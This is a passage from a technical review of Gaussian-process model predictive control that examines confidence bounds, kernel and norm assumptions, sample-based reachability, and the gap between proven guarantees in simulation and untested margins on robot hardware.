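The test case was a simulated quadrotor flying over a hill in two dimensions. Near the ground, the air under the rotors produces an extra vertical force, which the GP had to learn from 52 initial measurements. In this simulation, Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids grew exponentially and the calculation broke down after about one second of prediction, while the new tube stayed bounded. However, Koller and colleagues' method does not need a contraction metric, which designers cannot find for some nonlinear systems. For the quadrotor, finding the metric and doing the other advance calculations took 5.5 minutes.

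### Learning without losing the plan

New measurements generally narrow the GP's band, but they also move its centre, so a model update can invalidate a previously safe plan. Suppose the bound on the unknown force at some state is first $2 \pm 2$, or 0 to 4, and after more data becomes $3 \pm 1.5$, or 1.5 to 4.5. The new interval is narrower, but it includes forces between 4 and 4.5 that the old plan did not allow for.

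The 2025 formulation solves this by keeping several GPs from different times. The theorem covers all data set sizes at once, so the true value must lie in every GP's interval, and in this example the intervals overlap from 1.5 to 4. The planner may also use any weighted combination of the GPs' means as its prediction. The old mean of 2 still gives a maximum error of 2, so the old plan remains available. The new mean reduces this to 1.5, and a mix of one quarter old and three quarters new predicts 2.75 with a maximum error of 1.25. The optimiser chooses the weights along with the control inputs and removes GPs that no longer contribute.

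The theorem for this controller requires an initial plan that ends in a terminal set where the tube no longer grows. Besides recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction, it then guarantees, with the same chosen probability, that the planned trajectory converges to the target. The real system ends up near the target, at a distance limited by $\delta$.

Learning during the flight brought the simulated quadrotor to its terminal set 6 per cent sooner and reduced its tracking cost by 9 per cent. It also increased the average computation time per solver iteration from 51 to 89 milliseconds on a laptop. The control interval was 150 milliseconds and the solver was allowed up to 50 iterations, so this implementation would be too slow for a real quadrotor unless it stopped after one iteration. The simulation also departed from the theorem's assumptions by using $\beta = 3.0$ without calculating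 it and by taking the limits on the slope of the unknown force from the true force.

### Choosing beta

Both teams thus proved their theorems for one $\beta$ and ran their simulations with another. This is common practice. Scampicchio and colleagues write that $\beta$ is typically chosen heuristically because the theoretical value depends on quantities that are usually unknown, and that the heuristic choice is very useful in practice.

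If the GP uses the correct noise level, so that $R = \sigma$, the square root in the formula is at least $\sqrt{2\ln 20} = 2.45$ at a probability of 95 per cent. A guessed value of 2 is therefore too low even if the unknown function has norm zero. The theorem could support it at a probability of at most $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86 per cent. A guessed value of 3.0 leaves only 0.55 for the function's norm and the effect of the data combined.

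A smaller $\beta$ may still be adequate, because the theorem gives a value that is large enough but not necessarily the smallest that works. Fiedler and colleagues tested this with 50 artificial functions of norm 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy points and checked whether the band contained the whole function. With the correct kernel and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, $\beta$ was 4.20, and all 500,000 bands contained the whole function. The true failure rate is evidently far below 10 per cent, so $\beta$ could be smaller, but the theorem does not show how much smaller it can be for a new robot.

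The limit $B$ is the hardest part to justify, because data can give only a lower limit on the norm. In the slip model, if exact measurements of 1.1 and 0.3 lie two units apart, the smallest norm of any function through them is 1.11. If they lie half a unit apart, it is 1.80. The true function could have any larger norm, because it may vary between the measured points. The 2025 paper suggests adding a margin to such a lower limit, which is a reasonable engineering rule, but the size of the margin is again a guess.

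A designer who doubles the assumed norm $B$ to be safe also roughly doubles the safety margin, because the width of a GP-based uncertainty band is almost proportional to $B$. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares such a band with the best possible one for bounded noise. In a test with high noise and data on a regular grid, the best band was 20 units wide on average, and the GP-based band was 1,090. Doubling $B$ widened the best band to 24 and the GP-based one to 2,158.

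### The wrong kernel

The theorem also requires the designer to choose the right kernel without using the data. Engineers usually fit the length scale to the same data they use to compute the band, and the theorem does not cover this practice. Fiedler and colleagues tested a wrong length scale by generating functions with a length scale of 0.2 and setting the GP's to 0.5, which corresponds to smoother functions. The last column shows how many functions had a band that failed more often than permitted.

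| Permitted failure rate | $\beta$, correct kernel | $\beta$, length scale too long | Functions over the permitted rate, length scale too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 1% | 4.45 | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.1% | 4.67 | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.01% | 4.88 | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

With the correct kernel, no function exceeded the permitted rate. The wrong kernel also gave a smaller $\beta$, which narrowed the confidence bounds when they should have been wider.

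When the researchers built test functions the usual way, by adding up randomly placed kernels, they found no excess failures. The failures appeared only with functions built from a different set of basis functions. A designer who validates a band on convenient artificial examples could easily miss the cases where it fails.

A length scale that is too short is much less dangerous because it allows rougher functions. Fiedler and colleagues state that their theorem still holds unchanged in this case, and they saw no failures when they swapped the two length scales. Strictly, however, $B$ must also increase. A bell curve with a width of 0.5 has a norm of 1 under its own kernel, but relative to a length scale of 0.2 it has $\tau = 2.5$, and the formula above gives it a norm of 1.36. In one dimension, the norm can rise by a factor of up to $\sqrt{0.5/0.2} = 1.58$. A shorter length scale also widens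 the band between data points, which makes the controller more cautious.

Another possible remedy is to widen the band to allow for an error in the kernel itself. Fiedler and colleagues prove a theorem that does this, given only a limit on how far the assumed kernel can differ from the true one. When they repeated the test with the wrong length scale, the wider band contained every function every time. But it was about 95 units wide on average, while functions of norm 2 with this kernel always stay between −2 and 2. The band therefore gave less information than the norm limit alone, and no controller could have used it.

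The norm limit also conflicts with the GP prior. A function drawn from a GP with the squared-exponential kernel lies outside that kernel's RKHS with probability one, as Scampicchio and colleagues explain. A designer who takes the GP as a literal description of the robot must therefore reject the assumption behind the band. The posterior mean and standard deviation are the same in both theories, but the guarantees apply to different kinds of functions.

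The noise assumption is easier to check, because an engineer can hold a sensor still and record its errors. But real data can violate it in ways this test would miss. A camera might occasionally match the wrong landmark and report a position a metre away, or it might have a constant bias in low sun. Both controllers also require the exact current state for planning. Koller and colleagues mention that their proof extends to an uncertain state if the designer can enclose it in a known region, but this would enlarge the first ellipsoid and every later one.

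### What explicit assumptions allow

Fiedler and colleagues defend rigorous bounds by arguing that every application needs some assumption about the true system, and that their $\beta$ depends on quantities with a clear meaning, namely the desired probability, the size of the noise and a limit on the norm. A hand-picked $\beta$ has no such connection to the physical system, and they see no principled way to derive one from real-world properties. A controller that uses a hand-picked $\beta$ may work well, but it loses the guarantees that were the main reason for using the theory.

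Fiedler and colleagues demonstrated the alternative on a simulated mass on a spring with unknown friction. The only initial information about the friction term was that it lay between −7 and 7. They used 100 measurements to compute a band with a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, and inserted it into an existing robust MPC method. The tightened limits left the mass much more room to move, and the method's original proof still applied with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. They generated the friction from the kernel they gave to the GP, with the norm they assumed, so the premises were true by construction. The assumed norm alone restricted the friction to between −4 and 4, so part of the gain came from the assumption and not from the data.

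The defence is convincing for the noise level, which engineers can measure, but weaker for the RKHS norm. Few engineers could say whether the friction of a gearbox has a norm of 2 or 20, and Fiedler and colleagues leave open how to derive such a number from knowledge about a machine. A mechanic may well know how quickly friction can change with speed, but that limit on the slope does not determine the norm.

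Explicit assumptions still help engineers diagnose failures. If a robot with a properly computed band leaves its tube, either the data set was one of the rare ones for which the band fails or at least one assumption was false. Engineers can check the sensor records for outliers, look for an abrupt change in the ground, or compute whether the new data require a norm above $B$. If the same robot had used $\beta = 2$, they could only conclude that 2 was too small.

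## Planning over sampled dynamics functions

Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids grow quickly partly because they allow for model errors that change from step to step in ways no single function could produce. A planner can avoid this by drawing complete dynamics functions from the GP, simulating the robot under each one, and searching for inputs that keep the robot within its limits in every simulation. Each function stays the same throughout a simulation, so its errors persist as the real ones do. But a safety proof must also cover the real function, which is almost certainly not among the samples.

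### Margins from a thousand simulated plants

The option that requires the least computation is to do all the sampling before the machine starts. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* does this for batch processes in chemical production, where every run has the same length. The controller plans with only the GP's mean and keeps a fixed margin from each limit at each step. To set the margins, the method draws 1,000 possible plants from the GP, using the step-by-step conditioning described earlier, and simulates the controller on a full run of each.

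The method runs the first 1,000 simulations without margins, then uses how far the sampled plants stray from the predicted path to set a provisional margin for every limit and step. It multiplies all these margins by a common factor and adjusts the factor by bisection, with new simulations each time, until enough runs succeed. If 930 of 1,000 runs stay within every limit, a standard binomial bound gives 99 per cent confidence that the true success rate under the GP is at least 91 per cent. Counting successful runs requires no Gaussian approximation and accounts for the whole run, including the controller's corrections.

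The test case was a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a pigment over 240 hours, with a permitted risk of 10 per cent. Most of the controllers without margins exceeded the limit of 800 mg of nitrate per litre, by up to 50 mg, while those with margins stayed within it. Penalising the GP's variance at the next step made the controller follow paths similar to those in its data, which cut the average nitrate margin from 36 to 23 mg per litre. Each set of 1,000 simulations took 10 to 27 minutes, and the search used up to 16 sets. During operation, the controller took 48 to 135 milliseconds to compute each plan.

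The paper's guarantee assumes that the GP correctly describes the uncertainty about the plant. If an engineer has chosen too long a length scale, all 1,000 simulated plants are too smooth, and simulating more of them does not help. The search also weakens the stated confidence, because the paper accepts a result if the bound reaches 90 per cent in any of the 16 rounds. Each round has a 1 per cent chance of passing inadequate margins, so the overall chance could be up to 16 per cent. One further set of simulations with the final margins would fix this.

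### One input sequence for every sample

Margins computed in advance are valid only for the starting states and controller settings used in the simulations. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) therefore moves the sampling into the planner, which starts from the robot's current state. The paper first defines a problem that nobody can solve exactly. Every function inside the GP's confidence band gives a corrected version of the nominal model. The planner must find one sequence of inputs that, under all these corrected models, keeps the robot within its limits and brings it to a terminal set whose backup input works for all of them. The paper proves that, without process noise, a robot that applies the whole sequence and then the backup input stays safe for as long as it runs, with at least the probability that the band contains the true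 function.

The band contains infinitely many functions, so Prajapat and colleagues replace them with $N$ functions drawn from the GP and discard any draw that leaves the band. Suppose a robot has 20 cm of room on each side, and three sampled functions predict that it will drift sideways by −1, 0 and 2 cm per step. If the planner adds a steady correction of $c$ cm per step, the three simulated robots are at $10(c-1)$, $10c$ and $10(c+2)$ cm after ten steps. All three stay within bounds if $c$ is between −1 and 0. The planner chooses the value in this range with the lowest average cost over the samples.

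### Drawing values where the optimiser needs them

Like the zero-order method for the race cars, the planner uses sequential quadratic programming to improve a guess. The guess consists of the shared inputs $\hat u_i$ and a separate state sequence $\hat x_i^n$ for each sample $n$. Write $F^n$ for the nominal model corrected by sample $n$. In every iteration, the solver looks for changes $\Delta x$ and $\Delta u$ that make the new guess obey the tangent of $F^n$ at the old one:

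$$\hat x_{i+1}^n + \Delta x_{i+1}^n = F^n(\hat x_i^n,\hat u_i) + A_i^n\, \Delta x_i^n + B_i^n\, \Delta u_i ,$$

where $A_i^n$ and $B_i^n$ hold the slopes of $F^n$ with respect to the state and the input. The solver therefore needs the value and slopes of each sampled function, but only at the points on the current guess. A GP's values and slopes are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that follow from differentiating the kernel, so the algorithm can draw them together.

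In the next iteration the guess has moved, so the solver needs the same functions at new points. The algorithm adds each sample's earlier values and slopes to that sample's data, then draws the new ones conditional on all of it. For example, suppose the kernel has $\lambda = \eta = 1$, there are no measurements, and the first iteration drew the value 0.8 and the slope −0.4 at $z = 0$. If the guess moves to $z = 0.5$, the new value has mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.16. Conditioning on the earlier value alone would give a standard deviation of 0.47.

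By the product rule for conditional probabilities, the values drawn this way have the same joint distribution as values read from a complete function drawn at the start. Once the iterations converge, each trajectory is an exact simulation of one function drawn from the GP.

This order of work also suits parallel computation. An ordinary simulation has to go step by step, because each value determines where the next one is evaluated. The solver's guess already contains a state for every step, so the algorithm can draw the values along the whole horizon at once. It also processes all samples and output variables as one batch on a graphics processor.

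The table shows average times per plan in milliseconds for a simulated car with a horizon of 16 steps, each 60 milliseconds long.

| Samples | 1 iteration | 2 iterations | 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 43 | 109 |
| 20 | 32 | 64 | 165 |
| 80 | 111 | 235 | 668 |

With 20 samples and two iterations per plan, the car overtook other vehicles without breaking its limits. Planning took 64 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 60-millisecond control interval, but a single iteration would fit easily. To keep the computation from growing during the drive, the controller discards all but the most recent draws after each control step. The sampled functions can therefore change between control steps, and a plan that was safe for the old functions may not be safe for the new ones.

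### Tube width with twenty samples

Prajapat and colleagues compared three ways of predicting uncertainty on a simulated pendulum with completely unknown dynamics. The GP had 45 data points, the horizon was 31 steps of 15 milliseconds, and all three methods used the same input sequence and a confidence multiplier of 2.5. As a reference, the researchers simulated 200,000 functions sampled from the GP. The linearised method used on the race cars gave a tube much narrower than the reference, while Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids grew exponentially and became much wider. The region spanned by only 20 sampled trajectories was close to the reference. The paper shows these results only in plots, without measured widths. Because the reference functions came from the same GP, the comparison tests the propagation but not the learned model.

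However, a tube made of sampled trajectories tends to be too small. The robot could follow any of the sampled trajectories, but it could also follow others that lie outside all of them. In the one-dimensional system with a constant unknown offset of variance 1, a multiplier of 2.5 allows offsets up to 2.5. If the true offset is 2.4, there is a 96 per cent chance that all 20 samples fall below it. The planner would need about 1,500 samples for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one above it.

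The 2024 paper proves that the gap closes as the number of samples $N$ goes to infinity. In that limit, the probability that some sample comes within a chosen distance of the true function at any finite set of inputs is at least the probability of the confidence band. The sampled trajectories then cover the true reachable set. This result gives no guarantee for 20 samples or any other finite number. The car and pendulum simulations also omitted the terminal set, and the paper leaves proofs for repeated replanning to future work.

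### How many samples are enough

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many sampled functions are sufficient, requiring at least one to differ from the true function by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$ at every input. If each draw has probability $q$ of coming this close, all $N$ draws miss with probability $(1-q)^N$, so calculating a sufficient $N$ requires a lower bound on $q$.

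The limit has two factors. The first, $e^{-\phi(\epsilon)}$, is the small ball probability, which is the probability that a random draw stays within $\epsilon$ of the GP's mean everywhere. The second, $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|g-\mu\|^2}$, accounts for the distance between the mean $\mu$ and the true function $g$, measured in the RKHS norm of the GP's posterior kernel.

The constant offset provides a check. A draw from a standard normal distribution lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.0797. If the true offset is 1, the second factor is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, and the product is 0.048. The exact probability of drawing an offset between 0.9 and 1.1 is also 0.048. The planner needs 93 samples for a 99 per cent chance of at least one such draw.

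In the general theorem, a constant $C_D$ computed from the data and the assumed norm limit replaces the unknown $\frac{1}{2}\|g-\mu\|^2$. The required number is

$$N \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\big(1 - e^{-(C_D+\phi(\epsilon))}\big)},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Half of it covers the risk that $C_D$ is too small. If the measurement noise has a known bound, that risk disappears and $\delta$ replaces $\delta/2$.

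Like the GP error bands, the theorem assumes a bound on the true function's RKHS norm and does not assume that the function was drawn from the GP. This improves considerably on the bioreactor guarantee. The samples lie outside the RKHS, so none can equal the true function, but a sample can still come within $\epsilon$ of it.

The required number of samples grows roughly as $e^{\phi(\epsilon)}$, which can be enormous. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\phi(\epsilon)$ is at most a constant times $(\log 1/\epsilon)^{1+d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the GP. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the bound is a constant times $(1/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness.

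A simplified calculation shows the effect of dimension. Suppose the function's values at a few well-separated places are practically unrelated, each with standard deviation 1, and the true value at each place is one standard deviation from the mean. A sampled function has to come within 0.1 of the true value at every one of these places.

| Unrelated places | Chance per draw | Draws for a 99% chance of success |
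|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 93 |
| 2 | 0.23% | about 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.011% | about 41,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 690 billion | about 3 trillion |

A region that fits three such places along each axis contains three in one dimension and nine in two. Measurements greatly reduce the number of draws needed. If data reduce the standard deviation at each of the nine places to 0.05, the chance per draw rises to 21 per cent, and 20 draws are enough.

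A longer horizon has a similar effect if the sample only has to match the true function along the robot's path. Each new region the path enters adds another value to match, though a longer horizon adds very little if the robot stays near one operating point. The theorem requires a match everywhere, so its $N$ does not depend on the horizon. The horizon does affect the margin the planner must keep around each sample.

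### Balls around the samples

Even the closest sample may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at every step, and process noise adds up to $\bar w$. Let $L$ limit how much the true dynamics can increase the distance between two states in one step. The real robot's distance from the closest sample's trajectory after $k$ steps is then at most

$$r_k = \|B_d\|(\epsilon + \bar w)\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

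Nobody knows which sample is closest, so the predicted reachable set is the union of balls of radius $r_k$ around all the sampled states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the real robot's state at every step.

This is still worst-case propagation, but the error added at each step is much smaller. In the earlier interval example, with $L = 1.2$ and a model error of 1 cm per step, the half-width reached 26 cm after ten steps. If sampling reduces the remaining error to 0.05 cm per step, the balls reach a radius of 1.3 cm.

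At each replanning step, the robot's new position rarely matches every sample's prediction, and a sample that restarts from the measured state may now predict a violation. The 2025 controller therefore discards samples whose predictions differ too much from the robot's motion. It re-simulates the rest of the old plan from the measured state under each sampled function, and removes a sample if its new trajectory differs from its old one by more than an allowance $c_i$ at any step $i$. For example, if two samples predicted positions of 10 and 14 cm, the robot is at 10.2 cm and the first allowance is 0.5 cm, the controller discards the second sample.

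Prajapat and colleagues choose the allowances so that the sample closest to the true function always survives. The planner's margin at each step is the sum of all earlier allowances. When the plan moves forward by one step, every surviving trajectory shifts by at most $c_i$ and its required margin shrinks by exactly $c_i$, so the old plan, extended by the backup input, remains valid.

This proves recursive feasibility, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robot stays within its limits at every future step. The proof requires a valid first plan and a terminal set that works for every sampled function. Under further conditions on the cost function, the robot also settles near its target, at a distance that depends on $\epsilon$ and the noise.

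The closed-loop margin can be much larger than the radius of the balls. With $L = 1$, $\|B_d\| = 1$ and no noise, the balls have a radius of $20\epsilon$ after 20 steps, while the margin is $400\epsilon$. The margin is larger because $L$ applies to the true function, and a sampled function may separate nearby states faster. If all the sampled functions also satisfy the limit $L$, the margin falls to $20\epsilon$.

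This controller keeps its initial GP and uses new measurements only to discard samples, unlike the controller in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*. Neither paper compares the two methods, though Prajapat and colleagues mention that contraction metrics could replace their simple balls.

### From seventy samples to twenty million

In the first test of the theory, the researchers predicted a simulated car's path through a severe lane change, with inputs fixed in advance and no controller. The GP had 45 noise-free measurements on a regular grid, and the horizon was 51 steps of 60 milliseconds. The researchers calculated the tolerance for a 99 per cent guarantee with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. The tube narrowed as the number of samples rose, and eventually fitted inside the lane. Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids grew exponentially within 14 steps and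 then became too large to compute.

At 20 million samples, the theorem relies on each draw having a chance of about one in four million of matching all three of the car's unknown functions. The chances for the individual functions multiply, so 0.6 per cent for each is enough to produce a number this small. The researchers had already simplified the problem by treating speed as known, which left the GP with two inputs, compared with three in the 2024 car model.

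The second test used a complete controller to bring a pendulum upright. The pendulum has one unknown function with two inputs, and the GP had 36 measurements. For a tolerance of 0.002 and a 99.9 per cent guarantee, 70 samples were enough, which implies that each draw had at least a 9 per cent chance of meeting the tolerance. The controller stayed within all its limits in the simulated run. However, one solver iteration took an average of 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, while the pendulum's time step was 15 milliseconds, so this implementation would have to be seven times faster to control a real pendulum at that rate.

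The tests also did not meet all the theorem's conditions. Prajapat and colleagues estimated the small ball probability by counting how many sampled functions stayed close to the mean. This estimate has sampling error, and a computer can check each function at only finitely many inputs. They calculated the limit $L$ from the slopes of the sampled functions, although the theorem requires a limit for the true dynamics. The bound on the RKHS norm is as hard to justify as it was for the ellipsoids, and here a larger bound requires more samples. In the constant-offset example, raising the assumed limit on the offset from 1 to 3 multiplies the required number of samples by about $e^4$, or 55.

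## Why the approximate controllers work, and what their tests can show

The controllers with full proofs have run only in simulation, and the 2025 sampling controller is still too slow to control even a pendulum in real time. The controllers on real cars, arms and off-road vehicles plan fast enough, but nobody has proved that they will stay within their limits. The table below compares the cases. In the table, a method links the step errors if its predictions let a model error persist from one step to the next.

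| Case | Systems | Propagation rule | Step errors linked? | Tested on | Violations measured? | What the theory proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | cart-pole, robot arm, unicycle | moment matching | no | hardware and simulation | arm collisions; rates only in later simulations | nothing about state limits |
| Race cars | miniature and full-size cars | linearisation | no | hardware and simulation | some track departures noted, no rate | the zero-order solver finds a plan that meets the approximate limits |
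| Toronto path followers | robots of 50 to 900 kg | sigma points, or none | no | hardware | yes, by trial | nothing |
| Constant-offset system | one state variable | standard rule and full covariance | both versions | calculation | yes, exactly | the size of the standard rule's error |
| PETS | cart-pole, arm, half-cheetah | particles sent through an ensemble | only if each particle keeps its network | simulation | no | nothing |
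| Ellipsoids and tubes | pendulum, cart, quadrotor | worst case within an error band | yes, the band allows persistent errors | simulation | yes | limits hold indefinitely at a chosen probability, given a norm bound |
| Sampled functions | car, pendulum | one function per simulated trajectory | yes | simulation | yes | the same, given enough samples |

No row combines linked step errors with a test on hardware.

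### Seven guarantees among 33 applications

A larger survey shows the same division. Scampicchio and colleagues list 33 applications of GP-based MPC and mark those with closed-loop guarantees. Seven of the 19 simulations are marked, but none of the 14 hardware applications is. If guarantees and hardware were unrelated, the chance of all seven marks falling among the simulations would be only about 1 per cent.

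The seven guarantees also differ in strength. Two, for a batch reactor and a tank system, assume that the real plant follows the fitted GP exactly. One covers the stability of a stirred-tank reactor but not whether it stays within its limits, and one, for a plasma jet, assumes bounded uncertainty. Two quadrotor controllers treat the unknown disturbance as a function of time instead of the state. Only the seventh, for a quadrotor with nearly linear dynamics, is guaranteed to stay within its limits for every function inside a confidence region. The list omits Koller and colleagues' ellipsoid controller, which the review discusses elsewhere, and it predates the tube and sampling controllers of 2025. Adding these controllers would raise the number of guarantees but not the number demonstrated on hardware.

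Six of the 14 hardware applications propagate no uncertainty. Only five are listed with both a propagation rule and constraints: an off-road robot, a building's energy system, a robot arm and two racing projects. Success on hardware is therefore mostly evidence that the GP's mean prediction works, and much less often evidence that a propagated variance keeps a machine within its limits.

### Replanning and feedback

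If the controller knows the current state, the independence assumption causes no error in the first step of a plan, because there is no earlier model error for the new one to be related to. In the constant-offset system, the error begins at step 2, where a nominal risk of 2.3 per cent is actually 5.1 per cent, and grows after that. But a robot that replans at every step executes only the first step of each plan.

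Replanning gives the correct one-step risk only as an average over all the offsets the robot might have. Suppose the planner always keeps exactly its one-step margin from the limit, which is 2.83 when the offset and the noise each have variance 1. A robot with an offset of zero then crosses the limit in 0.2 per cent of steps. A robot with an offset of 2 crosses it in 20 per cent of steps, and almost certainly at least once in 20 steps. A controller that does not learn repeats the same mistake in every new plan. The Kalman filter on the compliant arm deals with this problem.

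Feedback also reduces the error in longer predictions, because it lowers the multiplier in the constant-offset system. Let $a$ be the closed-loop multiplier, the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step with the controller responding. A constant offset of variance 1 contributes a long-run variance of $1/(1-a)^2$, while an offset of the same variance redrawn at every step contributes $1/(1-a^2)$. The ratio of the first to the second is $(1+a)/(1-a)$, as in the earlier section.

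The table gives the consequences when the noise also has variance 1.

| Closed-loop multiplier $a$ | Variance ratio | True standard deviation | Predicted standard deviation | Actual risk with a nominal 2.3% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 7.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.7% |

Halving every deviation cuts the actual risk from 33 to 7.9 per cent, still more than three times the level the designer specified. The larger benefit is that the robot stays much closer to its path. The offset's contribution to the standard deviation falls from 20 to 2, so with feedback, a fixed distance that was far too small may be more than enough.

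A second simplification, which the race-car planner makes, is to leave future corrections out of the predictions. This can also offset the first. Suppose a planner does this in the example, predicting with $a = 0.95$ and independent errors, while the real system keeps replanning and behaves as if $a$ were 0.5. The predicted long-run standard deviation is 4.5 and the true one is 2.3, so a margin of two predicted standard deviations has a real risk of about 0.004 per cent. With both simplifications, the planner is far too cautious. This may partly explain why crude margins do well on a race track, but nobody has measured it there. An MPC controller also responds differently near a limit than far from it, so no single multiplier describes a real car.

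### Tested and plausible causes

The evidence is strongest for the benefit of a better mean prediction. The race cars, the compliant arm and the fast drones all followed their paths more accurately or moved faster once a GP corrected the nominal model. Accuracy also makes constraint violations less likely, even if the controller doesn't use the predicted variance. For example, a robot that stays within 2 cm of its path hardly needs a safety margin to avoid a ditch 30 cm away.

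The nominal models probably help too, because they leave the GP with only a small correction to learn. The uncertainty about that correction can then also be small, and wrongly assuming independence does little damage when the variance is small. However, the usual experiments compare a nominal model with and without a GP and do not vary the quality of the nominal model.

The Toronto hardware trials on loose ground are good evidence that some margin helps while the model is poor, but not that the propagated variance was the right size.

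According to Scampicchio and colleagues, Polymenakos and others derived a formal bound on the error of approximate one-step predictions and added it to PILCO's safety check. In simulations, the bound improved safety in systems where moment matching severely underestimated the uncertainty. Underestimating the variance can therefore cause failures that a better estimate prevents, at least in some simulated systems.

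Another plausible reason the controllers work is that their training data come from the conditions in which they operate, though this explanation has less direct support. As the review notes, GP models usually learn from recordings of a machine under control, so most of the data lie where the machine normally operates. The mean is accurate there and the model uncertainty is small. Wang and Zhang observe that the first Toronto controller learned corrections tied to the position on a particular path. A later controller, which learns errors relative to the path, was meant to transfer better to unfamiliar routes. The change suggests that the earlier results depended on repeating the same path, but it is not a controlled test.

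Hand-tuning may matter as much as any of these. When engineers widen a margin until the robot behaves well, they also correct for errors in the variance, without knowing how large those errors are. The correction is valid only for the robot and conditions used in tuning. The benefit of replanning has a sound mathematical explanation, but the robot studies in the table keep the replanning rate fixed, so they do not measure how much replanning contributes.

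### A reactor with softened limits

*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* combines several of these causes in one controller. The 2026 study simulates a reactor that makes a polymer in two-hour batches. The reaction releases a lot of heat, and the temperature must stay within 2°C of 90°C to give the right product. The temperature the reactor would reach if all cooling failed must also stay below 109°C. The reactor model has ten state variables and three control inputs.

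The controller has no nominal model. Its first data come from a single batch run by a conventional feedback controller, and the researchers refit the GP with the new measurements after each batch. The controller replans every 50 seconds and plans 12 steps ahead. It uses linearisation, treats the errors at successive steps as independent, and ignores the covariances between state variables.

In the first task, the controller had to hold the temperature at 90°C. After four batches, the tracking error was 83 per cent lower than in the initial batch. In the first and tenth batches, the controller kept all its limits whether or not it used chance constraints. The target lies midway between the temperature limits, and the objective itself penalises uncertainty, since the expected squared error is

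$$\mathbb{E}[(T - 90)^2] = (m - 90)^2 + s^2$$

for a predicted temperature $T$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The controller therefore had two reasons to stay away from the limits before any chance constraint took effect. A clean record on this task is no evidence about the margin.

The second task was to make as much polymer as possible, which pushes the temperature towards its upper limit. Each version of the controller ran 20 times. The version without the variance in its constraints severely broke both the quality and the safety limits in the first batch, and large violations continued in later batches even though the data by then included examples of them. With 95 per cent chance constraints, none of the 20 runs broke a limit in the first batch, and the average violation over the early batches was 10 to 100 times smaller than in the other version. The cautious controller made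 much less polymer at first, but by about the seventh batch both versions had settled near the output of a controller with a perfect model. Because the two versions differ only in the constraints, the comparison clearly tests whether a margin based on the variance helps.

However, some of these constraints were softened, as mentioned earlier. They add a penalty $\alpha s$ to the objective, where $s$ now stands for the amount by which a plan exceeds the tightened limit. If exceeding the limit by one degree adds a penalty of 1,000 and yields extra polymer worth 400, the optimiser keeps to the limit. If the extra polymer is worth 1,500, it exceeds the limit. With a large enough $\alpha$, the planner behaves as if the limit were strict whenever it can find an admissible plan, and otherwise looks for the violation with the smallest penalty.

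The paper nevertheless recommends chance constraints because they "provide guarantees for process safety up to a high confidence level". That claim is too strong for the limits it softened. The printed formula for the soft limit also contradicts the stated 95 per cent level, because taken literally it gives a factor of −1.64, which loosens the limit. The first batches were cautious, which suggests a misprint rather than an error in the simulations.

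The results do not confirm the 95 per cent figure either. If each of the 144 control steps in a batch had an independent 5 per cent risk of a violation, almost every batch would contain one. The real risk in the first batch was evidently much lower, probably because the controller stayed where the initial data were dense. The 20 runs differed only in their measurement noise. The simulation included no disturbances, such as changes in raw material quality, and assumed that the controller could measure every state variable, including the mass of polymer in the reactor.

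### Where the help runs out

Replanning helps only if the robot can still correct an error after noticing it. A vehicle that needs two seconds to stop must base its current decision on a prediction two seconds ahead. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, that is step 20, where the independence error can be large. A margin that is too narrow at that step can make the controller brake too late, even though it never carries out that step of the plan.

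In an unstable system, deviations grow on their own. If the multiplier in the constant-offset system is 1.05 instead of 0.95, the true standard deviation after 20 steps is 34, but the predicted one is 11. The true one then keeps growing instead of levelling off at 20. Feedback can stabilise such a system, but only while the motors are strong enough.

Suppose a controller reduces the multiplier from 0.95 to 0.5 by pushing back with 0.45 times the deviation. With a constant offset of 2, the state then settles at 4, where the controller has to push with a force of 1.8. If the motor can deliver at most 1, the state drifts to 20. In the unstable system, the same motor cannot bring the state back once it is beyond 20, even without an offset. A variance calculated for unlimited feedback does not account for either effect of the motor's limit.

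The later path follower that Wang and Zhang describe has a similar weakness. To make the error dynamics linear, it divides the desired correction by $v \cos \varepsilon_H$, where $v$ is the speed and $\varepsilon_H$ is the heading error. A robot pointing 80 degrees away from its path therefore needs almost six times the turn rate of a well-aligned robot to make the same correction. At 90 degrees, the formula divides by zero.

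On new terrain, both the predicted mean and the variance can become unreliable, for example when a robot learns a path in summer and then drives it in snow. A standard GP describes a fixed relation between the inputs and the motion, which Scampicchio and colleagues point out is not enough if the environment changes. Models that include time can give less weight to old data. The review found no direct use of GPs over both time and state in MPC, although the 2026 paper on real-time online learning proposes one. Even with such a model, the robot would have to drive on snow to collect the data needed to learn how it moves there.

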